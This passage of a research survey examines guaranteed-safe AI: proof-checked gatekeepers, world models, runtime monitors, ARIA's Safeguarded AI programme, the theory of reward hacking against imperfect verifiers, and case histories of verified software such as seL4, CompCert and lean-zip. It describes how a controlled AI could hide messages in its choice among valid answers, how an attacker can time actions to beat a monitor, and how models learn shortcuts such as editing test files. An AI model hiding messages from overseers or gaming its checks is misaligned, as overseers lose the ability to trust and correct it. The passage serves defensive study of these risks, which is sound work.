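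Tegmark and Omohundro also propose replacing the neural network in the finished system with ordinary code. Developers would train a network on a task, use automated tools to extract the algorithm it had learned, rewrite that algorithm as code, and prove that the code meets the specification. For example, a network that controls the tank might turn out to follow the simple rule $u=49.5-T$. Under the engineers' model, the next temperature is then $49.5+d$, which is never above 50. This short proof covers every temperature in advance, so no gatekeeper has to check each action.

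Once verified code replaces the network, any hidden aims the network had no longer matter. But many skills may have no compact algorithm to extract. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A gatekeeper needs only the equivalent of the rules, so it may be feasible even where distilling the network into code is not.

### Guarantees about a model and guarantees about the world

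Computer scientists were arguing about the value of proofs about programs long before anyone wanted to verify AI. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it. They thought nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs require. James Fetzer objected on different grounds in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). He argued that a proof can apply to an algorithm as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades.

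Proof assistants have weakened the 1979 argument, since a kernel can check a tedious proof as well as an elegant one. But people still have to read the specification and the world model, and software cannot decide for them whether these describe what matters. Fetzer's argument is harder to answer with better software, and the main criticism of guaranteed-safe AI is a version of it.

Andrew Dickson makes that criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two critiques that Ammann considers the most substantive. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He concludes that proofs about AI systems will likewise apply only to simplified and uncertain representations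 of the world.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for much that could not. For example, if a tank's disturbance never exceeds 0.7, the statement "the disturbance is at most 1.0" is imprecise but true. Ammann also notes that engineers can often leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, which Ammann calls good enough for beating most humans. In DeepMind's published 2024 study, the robot won 13 of its 29 matches, beating all the beginners and none of the advanced players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on that simulation's errors, so the example shows that a rough model can support competent play,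 but not that it can support a guarantee.

As a further safeguard, Ammann recommends a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler and more conservative backup controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the system off is not always an option, because a self-driving car, for example, is dangerous without a controller.

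The other critique that Ammann singles out is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment under Ammann's post that is apparently his, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. He likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

He is wrong that it would be pointless, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. Suppose the tank is at 40 degrees and the AI acts to raise it by one degree, but the temperature rises by two. The monitor can calculate a disturbance of 1.0, twice what the model allows, and switch to the backup with eight degrees to spare. But if the first large disturbance comes at 48 degrees, straight after an action of +1.5, the tank is already at 50.5 when the monitor raises the alarm. So monitoring works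 well against errors that first appear in harmless conditions, but much less well against an attacker who can choose when to strike. His complaint is a fair criticism of the name, though. A researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI similarly said in the same discussion that "guaranteed" is a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument that accurate world models are possible. They argue that the scenarios that worry people most involve AI systems reliably carrying out complicated plans, which they could hardly do if such models were impossible. But an accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. Engineers need a model they can write down and audit, and the argument gives no reason to expect one.

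### How much anyone has to measure

Even with perfect physical laws, prediction requires data about the present state of the world, and Dickson argues that for most serious threats the data will be too incomplete. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data. In the tank example, if the thermometer may be off by 0.2 degrees, a reading of 48 means the tank could be as hot as 48.2. The gatekeeper then accepts actions up to +1.3 instead of +1.5, and the proof still holds.

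This works for a tank because a small error in measurement causes only a small error in the prediction. Ammann concedes that the approach suits well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

The two sides disagree more sharply about biology. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus would be harmful requires simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a narrower test. A program would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases. Ammann admits the test is beyond current capabilities. It also deals only with infection, so it would miss a sequence that codes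 for a toxin.

Omohundro answers the same objection by saying that he and Tegmark never proposed judging automatically which DNA sequences are safe. In their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That is much more realistic to prove, but safety would still depend on the board being right about every sequence on the list. The framework paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, is more ambitious. One of its examples is an AI agent that would verify each sequence's risk.

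### Short horizons

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but argues that it would not matter much, because developers could deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

A design called the black-box simplex architecture goes further by pairing an advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, with a simple baseline controller that engineers trust. The verifier proves only that the system will stay in a state from which the baseline controller can recover for the next two steps or so, not that the advanced controller will always behave safely. If it can't prove this, the baseline controller takes over. The tank with slow cooling works this way, since the limit of +1.0 leaves just enough room for the cooling to start.

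The design keeps the time horizon short while still providing lasting protection, but it needs a trusted controller that can always bring the system back to safety. For a tank, a controller that cools it is enough. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI that advises a government or publishes text, where nobody can undo the effects of an output once people have read it.

### Writing down what counts as harm

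Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalize. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead forbid an AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. Even if both problems were solved, people would disagree about borderline cases.

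Ammann's main answer is that the specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can rule out certain states, such as a tank above 50 degrees, and leave the task itself to a separate specification. AI tools could look for gaps by generating surprising cases that the draft specification allows. Outsiders can also read an explicit specification and object to it, which is harder with an instruction left to a language model's interpretation. An explicit text does help, but readers may still miss what it leaves out, as audits of existing specifications have found.

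Ammann rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. This is a large concession, since people use today's most capable systems mainly through language. Another commenter raised the same difficulty by asking for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Somebody suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate people, but added that nobody knows the number.

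Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss its importance. Ammann's best reply is that narrow applications can still reduce large risks. Verified software for power grids and water supplies would give a hostile AI, or a person using one, fewer ways to cause a disaster. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not consider it an AI safety agenda. They disagree less about the technique than about whether protecting the world from AI counts as making AI safe. Such protection reduces the damage a misaligned system could do but does not make the system less misaligned.

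### Messages hidden in correct answers

A boxed prover can hide a message in its choice among valid proofs, and a controller can do the same with its choice among acceptable actions. Suppose the tank's controller works in steps of 0.1 degrees and can cool by at most one degree. At 48 degrees it has 26 acceptable actions, so its choice carries up to $\log_2 26\approx 4.7$ bits. If it had 26 options every minute, it could send about 6,800 bits a day to anyone who reads the temperature log.

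Ammann's remedy, like Christiano's, is to give the AI no choice between solutions. Ammann would do this by requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by either giving the answer or withholding it. For the tank, the engineers could require the action that brings the temperature closest to a target. Where requiring a unique solution is impractical, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

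One commenter noted that timing and energy use could still carry a signal. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work has solutions that anyone could prove both correct and unique, and nobody offered an estimate. The fraction may be high for control problems with a numerical target, but it is probably close to zero for most writing, design and research.

### Whether the proof belongs to the machine, and whether AI will help in time

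Dickson raises two further problems. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine has no simple way to confirm that it describes the machine in front of them, or that nobody has secretly changed the wiring. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but admits that these work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's verified components would then be required for the gatekeeper rather than optional, at least where the parties don't trust each other.

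Dickson also argues that AI may already be too dangerous by the time it can build the models and write the specifications, which he thinks is the hardest work. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce counterexamples to it, with human experts auditing the result. In support, Ammann cites rapid progress in automated theorem proving, where the success rate on one benchmark rose from 26 to 63 percent in a year. But Dickson had already accepted that AI will help people find proofs. Ammann's evidence on modelling was thinner, mainly an early research system called WorldCoder and the general usefulness of programming assistants.

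Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old and pointed to the projects that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA gave £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The plan was to build a gatekeeper workflow for real industries. One part of the programme would develop modelling and proof tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for application projects, set out to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond ordinary AI. The stretch goal was for an operator in a field such as energy or transport to be using a safeguarded system in daily work by 2028.

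The call limited applications to problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are not too sensitive to initial conditions, so it included some of the critics' restrictions from the start. It also excluded verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. The programme was meant to prove that the method works for physical systems, which is harder.

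According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part in the applications work. One Oxford project deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's power grid will have to coordinate. Learning systems could let each device make its own decisions, but grid operators have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The team planned to write the safety specifications and a graded series of test problems. The other Oxford project uses probabilistic models to check AI tools that manage business processes.

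The programme changed course before its main demonstrations took place. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the competition for £18 million of machine learning research. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He also thought he would probably have selected no team. ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems as well, but let the existing projects finish.

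Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million would go to the tools instead, and that the first applications would be in cybersecurity. The tools are meant to let many AI agents write formal models and proofs while people focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, where errors would do the most damage. Cybersecurity came first because AI is making attacks easier and because an earlier American programme had shown that verified components could withstand sustained attack.

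The thesis also dropped one of the original aims. Dalrymple had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged timely international agreement on this "less likely" and turned to making society more resilient. An update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a related reason for ending the second phase: events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Even a gatekeeper with good proofs can't restrain an openly available model that someone runs without it.

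ARIA changed direction because AI progressed quickly and the politics looked unpromising, not because a gatekeeper had let something dangerous through, so none of this shows that the method fails. The decision on machine learning partly supports Ammann against Dickson, since AI became useful for formal work sooner than the programme had planned for. But the move to cybersecurity returns the programme to the area that the 2024 call had set aside as already accepted, and postpones the test that the critics asked for.

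Early results from the applications are mostly groundwork, as planned for the first phase. ARIA's page features a team working on medicine supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now building and testing products with industrial partners. ARIA's description includes no figures on how well a guarantee worked in a running supply chain.

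The cybersecurity work should produce clearer evidence. A newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces a call, opened in September 2026, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they have allowed for. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system they verify.

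## What theory predicts when a model is trained hard against an imperfect check

Developers can train a model with the same check that a gatekeeper uses to block bad outputs. In 2025, Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a program can check a solution in seconds, it can check many solutions at once, its results closely match their quality, and it can rank them by how good they are.

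Overseers and developers want mostly the same things from a check. If it takes a second and can run on thousands of outputs at once, overseers can inspect everything a model produces, and developers can reward or penalize the model millions of times. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, which also helps both. But a check can be fast and run at scale without tracking quality closely, and training against it will still make more and more outputs pass.

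### How many accepted answers are correct

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Assume for now that it accepts every correct answer. Accepted answers then make up $p+(1-p)f$ of the total, and the share of them that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and has a false-positive rate of 2 percent. If the model is right 30 percent of the time, then out of 10,000 answers the verifier accepts all 3,000 correct ones and 140 of the 7,000 wrong ones, so about 96 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, the verifier accepts 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about 34 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases,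 but the model produces far more wrong answers for every right one on the harder task.

A developer might hope to get around this by sampling answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this cannot work, because another attempt is no less likely to be a false positive than the last one. If the attempts are independent, the first answer to pass has the same 34 percent chance of being correct whether it comes on the first try or the fiftieth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ attempts. Writing $s$ for the share of answers that pass, it is

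$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, which leaves $p/s$, the share calculated above. For the harder task:

| Attempts | Correct answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Nothing passes | Correct answer, if $f$ were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% | 9.6% |
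| 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the case in the last column, where more attempts improve the results. With a weaker check, no number of attempts will let this weaker model match one that is right 40 percent of the time on its first try.

More attempts can make the outcome worse if wrong answers do enough damage. When only 34 percent of accepted answers are correct, submitting one has a negative expected value if the loss from an error is more than about half the gain from a correct answer. In a mixed set of tasks, the easy ones tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to tasks where $p$ is low. Stroebl and colleagues found that on a standard set of programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free.

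### Training as a filter

Training against the verifier makes the model itself more likely to produce answers that pass. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take as their baseline a known result about training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the best possible trained model gives it a probability proportional to

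$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Compared with rejected answers, every accepted answer gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, whether it is right or wrong. Training therefore works like a filter: it removes rejected answers and leaves the mix of accepted ones as it was. A weaker penalty means harder training and a larger factor. On the task where the model starts at 1 percent correct, the results are:

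| Factor gained by accepted answers | Reward (share accepted) | Correct | Accepted errors | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 7.9% | 15.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 25.3% | 50.1% | 67% |
| No limit | nearly 100% | 33.6% | 66.4% | nearly 100% |

The model is now right 34 times as often, and an accepted answer is exactly as likely to be correct as before. But the check used to catch 98 percent of the wrong answers and now catches almost none. In 100 requests, the original model would have produced about two undetected errors, while the trained one would produce about 66. A false-positive rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

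This rule never lowers correctness on a single task, because no answer gains more than the correct one. Of the eight sorting programs, two sorted correctly and one returned an empty list, so the filter would end with two-thirds correct programs and one-third that return an empty list. Training can end with only empty lists only if it shifts the balance among the programs that pass.

### Random errors and persistent errors

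The filter calculation assumes that the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systematic errors, which depend on the question and the answer, from random noise, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

Random noise mostly averages out. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and any wrong answer with probability $f$, as if by rolling dice. A model that is correct with probability $P$ then earns an average reward of

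$$\tau P+f(1-P)=f+(\tau-f)P.$$

As long as $\tau$ is larger than $f$, the model can raise the average only by being correct more often. A wrong answer that passes once by luck will fail 49 times out of 50 if the model keeps giving it, so training soon stops favouring it. The noise still slows learning, because telling good answers from lucky ones takes more samples. Egashira and colleagues cite Rad and colleagues, who found in a theoretical analysis that perfect learning is possible when $\tau-f$ is positive and that training collapses when it is negative.

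If a verifier makes the same error every time, the error doesn't average out over training. For example, if a test suite includes no negative numbers, a program that fails only on negative numbers earns full reward every time, just like a correct program. A verifier might accept only 2 percent of the starting model's wrong answers, but that low rate offers no protection once the model has learned to reliably produce the kind of wrong answer it accepts.

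Likewise, checking an answer repeatedly helps only to the extent that the checker's errors are random. On the harder task, requiring every answer to pass twice would cut a random false-positive rate from 2 percent to 0.04 percent and raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 34 to 96 percent. If the errors are persistent, the share stays at 34 percent. Ordinary tests and proof checkers give the same result each time, so running them again doesn't help.

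When the verifier is another language model, whose verdict on the same answer may vary, taking a majority vote can lower the share of correct answers among those that pass. Iyengar proves that, in the limit of many samples, this happens exactly when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose a judge accepts a plausible but wrong answer 60 percent of the time and a correct one 90 percent of the time. With enough votes, the majority will almost always accept both, so false acceptances grow by about two-thirds and true ones by only about a ninth.

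### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when training makes a model worse at its task while its reward goes up. Let $A$ be the share of answers that pass and $h$ the share of passing answers that are wrong, so that correctness is $A(1-h)$. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and smooth training that always moves in the direction that raises reward fastest. Reward rises and correctness falls over some stretch of such training if and only if, at some moment,

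$$A\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot A,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass, and the left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing answers are wrong. In a pure filter $h$ never changes, so the condition never holds.

Late in training, a much smaller rise in the share of passing answers that are wrong is enough to lower correctness, the share of all answers that are correct. At the start of the harder task, 3 percent of answers pass and 66 percent of those are wrong. If the pass rate rises to 5 percent, correctness falls only if the wrong share rises above 80 percent. But if 90 percent of a model's answers already pass and half of those are wrong, a rise in the pass rate to 92 percent lowers correctness if the wrong share rises above 51 percent. In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when 10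 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 percent were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

Graded rewards can change the mix. Wei says that being able to rank solutions helps training, but it also allows a wrong answer to earn more than a correct one. Suppose programs get a bonus for speed, so that a shortcut which passes the tests earns 1.0 and a correct but slower program earns 0.9. Under the filter formula, the odds of getting the shortcut rather than the correct program grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.02$ that is about 148, which turns odds of two to one into nearly 300 to one. The model ends up correct about 0.3 percent of the time, down from 1 percent, with a reward close to the maximum. Grading by the fraction of tests passed is safer if the tests are right, because a correct program passes all of them and nothing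 can score higher.

Training by small steps, which is how developers do it in practice, also departs from the filter. Li and colleagues consider a model with separate parameters for each question, and two answers that earn equal reward. If their current probabilities are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $V$ is the model's pass rate on the question, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\ \propto\ (\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V).$$

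Among the answers the check accepts, training favors the one the model already gives most often. On the harder task, the model gives the correct answer 1 percent of the time and wrong answers that pass the check 2 percent of the time. If those errors are all the same wrong answer, it grows relative to the correct one and can eventually displace it. If they are split among fifty different wrong answers, each rarer than the correct one, the correct answer grows relative to them.

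Real models use the same parameters for every question, so what a model learns on one question affects the others. To study this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny neural network to multiply single digits. With only 64 questions and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs every question had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many or all of the questions shared one. The false-positive rate was the same in all runs.

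Training on a question whose check accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on every question, and training on a question whose check rejects it makes the model less likely to. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer becomes more likely overall when the fraction of questions whose checks accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate. In an experiment with 64 questions, about 13 percent of the network's accepted answers were wrong before training. Training cut this to 2.5 percent when each question's check accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 checks accepted the same one, the average after training was 16 percent, though ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. With a simpler training method, the network ended up giving only the shared wrong answer, and accuracy fell from about 44 percent to zero. When each question had its own copy of the network,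 the number of questions sharing the error made no difference.

Sharing parameters can therefore protect a model as well as corrupt it. Training tends to remove tricks that work on only one task, because they fail on the others, but it reinforces tricks that work on every task, such as editing the test file. Whether this holds for large language models is an open question, since the network had about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in it beforehand.

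Moya and colleagues demonstrated a collapse in a small language model, on a task they designed to have an easy shortcut. The model had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, 99.4 percent of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

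### A perfect verifier with an incomplete specification

One might blame all of this on sloppy verifiers and expect a sound one to put it right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that shows why soundness isn't enough. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and a trained model is one example. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be how well a policy $\pi$ does on average by the true goal, and $J_2(\pi)$ how well it does by the reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

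$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the reward is unhackable, and an increase in reward can never come with a decrease in what people want.

The sorting specification that asks only for ordered output gives a hackable reward, even with a sound verifier. A model that always returns an empty list passes every time, while one that sorts correctly 90 percent of the time and otherwise crashes passes less often, so the reward ranks the useless model higher. For the formula to describe useful answers, $f$ has to be measured against the purpose rather than the specification.

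A nearly complete specification doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable if the robot must choose rooms without randomness, but hackable if it can choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time gets 1.5 rooms clean on average and earns 0.5. Cleaning only the attic gets just one room clean but earns 1, so the worse policy earns more reward.

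They prove that this is general. If policies can vary continuously, as probabilities can, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two is constant. This holds even among only the policies that already score well. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable rewards exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so the finite result is only limited reassurance.

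That paper proves a similar result for planning with an inaccurate world model. If the policies can vary continuously, some will look better than others in the model but turn out worse in reality, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or ranks them all equally. The result applies to systems that search for the highest score. A gatekeeper that only enforces a limit, like the one for the heated tank, needs a cautious model, but the model doesn't have to rank policies correctly.

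The theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts harmless cases. For example, it counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot would earn nothing for solving climate change, but no robot will learn to do that while learning to wash dishes. Moya and colleagues address this gap by deriving a condition for when training does pass through such a pair of policies.

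### Whether hardening can keep pace

Optimists reply that developers can improve the verifier as fast as the tasks get harder. Under the formula, keeping 96 percent of accepted answers correct while $p$ falls from 30 percent to 1 percent requires the false-positive rate to fall from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent, a factor of 42. If each new test caught half of the errors that still got through, six more tests would be enough, and developers could reuse them on every later answer. Models also get better at any given task, which raises $p$, so more of the answers that the existing verifier accepts are correct. Developers would also have a strong motive to improve the verifier if, as commenters on Byrnes's essay suspected, extreme capabilities depend on solving reward hacking.

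The assumption that each test catches half the errors is the weak point. The errors that remain are the ones earlier tests missed, so more tests of the same kind will probably catch a smaller share, and training makes those errors more common. Developers therefore have to harden the verifier against the mistakes the current model makes, and a raw count of the verifier's faults is a poor guide. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their multiplication verifier. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every question, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. After training, the network was 98.7 percent accurate with the first repair and 90.9 percent accurate with the second. With larger training steps, the gap was 38 points. Reward was above 97 percent in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

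Moya and colleagues prove that no one can use the training record alone to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, because the verifier would have given the same verdicts. No method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce these errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof does not apply to people who read the answers, since they bring information that is not in the record.

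Audits supply that information. Moya and colleagues add a correction to training that reduces the errors auditors find without slowing the immediate rise in acceptance. They prove that the correction lowers errors and raises correctness if the audits cover the errors the model makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh training's tendency to increase errors. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2 percent. This is good evidence that hardening can work without auditing every accepted answer. However, the result depended on auditors who were always right, which is easy to arrange for rows of digits but hard for a large program.

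Developers can also add learned reward models, or monitors that read a model's reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) predicts that these will catch much of the obvious cheating, but notes that once their verdicts count towards the reward, the model is trained against them too. It can then earn reward by exploiting their persistent errors, just as it can by exploiting the verifier's.

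Another option is to train less hard. *We need to RL less*, an opinion piece, attributes reward hacking in recent models to too much optimization pressure on programming and similar skills. Stopping early helps if correctness has begun to fall, but in the pure filter it reduces correct answers along with errors. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same drawback. In the multiplication experiment where each question had its own wrong answer, training had been removing the errors by itself. A strong penalty prevented this and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

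## Case histories of verified software and proof checkers

In theory, a proof checker is a verifier with a false-positive rate of zero. Engineers have used proof checkers on working software for nearly two decades, and mathematicians have begun to rely on them for proofs too long for anyone to read, so we can now compare the theory with practice. Code proved correct has held up very well. Most of the problems have come from the unproved code around it and, since early 2026, from faults in the checkers themselves, many of which people found with the help of AI.

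### Verified software under test

An operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) controls a computer's memory and processor and keeps other programs apart. "seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, presents a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, with a machine-checked proof that the code does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and program. The proof took about 20, of which roughly nine went into reusable tools and methods. That ratio fits what Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, recalls of Microsoft in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. He says that proving a program had no bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography.

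Testing had found 16 faults in seL4's C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. But Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, but the hardware was still assumed to be correct. In 2018 the Meltdown and Spectre attacks showed that ordinary processors can leak one program's secrets to another through how long operations take. The proof's model of the processor didn't represent time, so the proof could not rule out such leaks.

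Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq (then called Coq), that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. In 2009, Leroy estimated that the work had taken about three person-years. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers, many of them in the widely used GCC and LLVM. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert and found no wrong code produced by its proved optimization passes.

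CompCert had faults outside its verified parts. Its front end, which nobody had verified at the time, misread some programs. Its formal description of the PowerPC processor also left out the maximum size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have. The proof was still valid because it was about the description rather than the processor itself. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the bad instruction.

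In "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined programs that run on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. They read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs covered them. Eleven faults were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers then built a toolkit to test these three areas, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

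DARPA, the American military research agency, tested verified components against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. At the start, a team of professional hackers could easily take over the programme's aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt the software, using seL4 to separate its parts on an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. In 2015 the hackers got six weeks with it. They began inside one partition of its computer, a better position than a real attacker would normally have, but could not get from there to the flight controls. Much of Little Bird's software had no proof of correctness, but a small proved core protected the flight controls by confining the rest, which takes less work than proving everything. The result is weaker evidence about attackers in 2026, who can run AI agents around the clock for much longer than six weeks.

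### lean-zip

The newest case involves AI on both sides. lean-zip is a library, written in Lean, that compresses and decompresses files in common formats such as gzip and ZIP. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives the labour behind it: Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it between February and April 2026 in about 660 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Two months is very little by the standards of seL4, although a compression library is also a much easier thing to specify. One of the main theorems is that for every input $d$ smaller than one gibibyte and every compression level $\ell$,

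$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell)) = d.$$

The theorem does not say that the compressed file is smaller, and a program that copies its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it too. It also covers only files that the library itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a malformed one. (The library passed a test suite as well, and further proofs cover some of its internal steps.)

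*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break it. The author gave the code to a Claude agent and removed the theorems and documentation first, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was "correct". The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. After some 19 hours and 105 million runs it had found no memory fault in the library's own Lean code. It had found two faults elsewhere:

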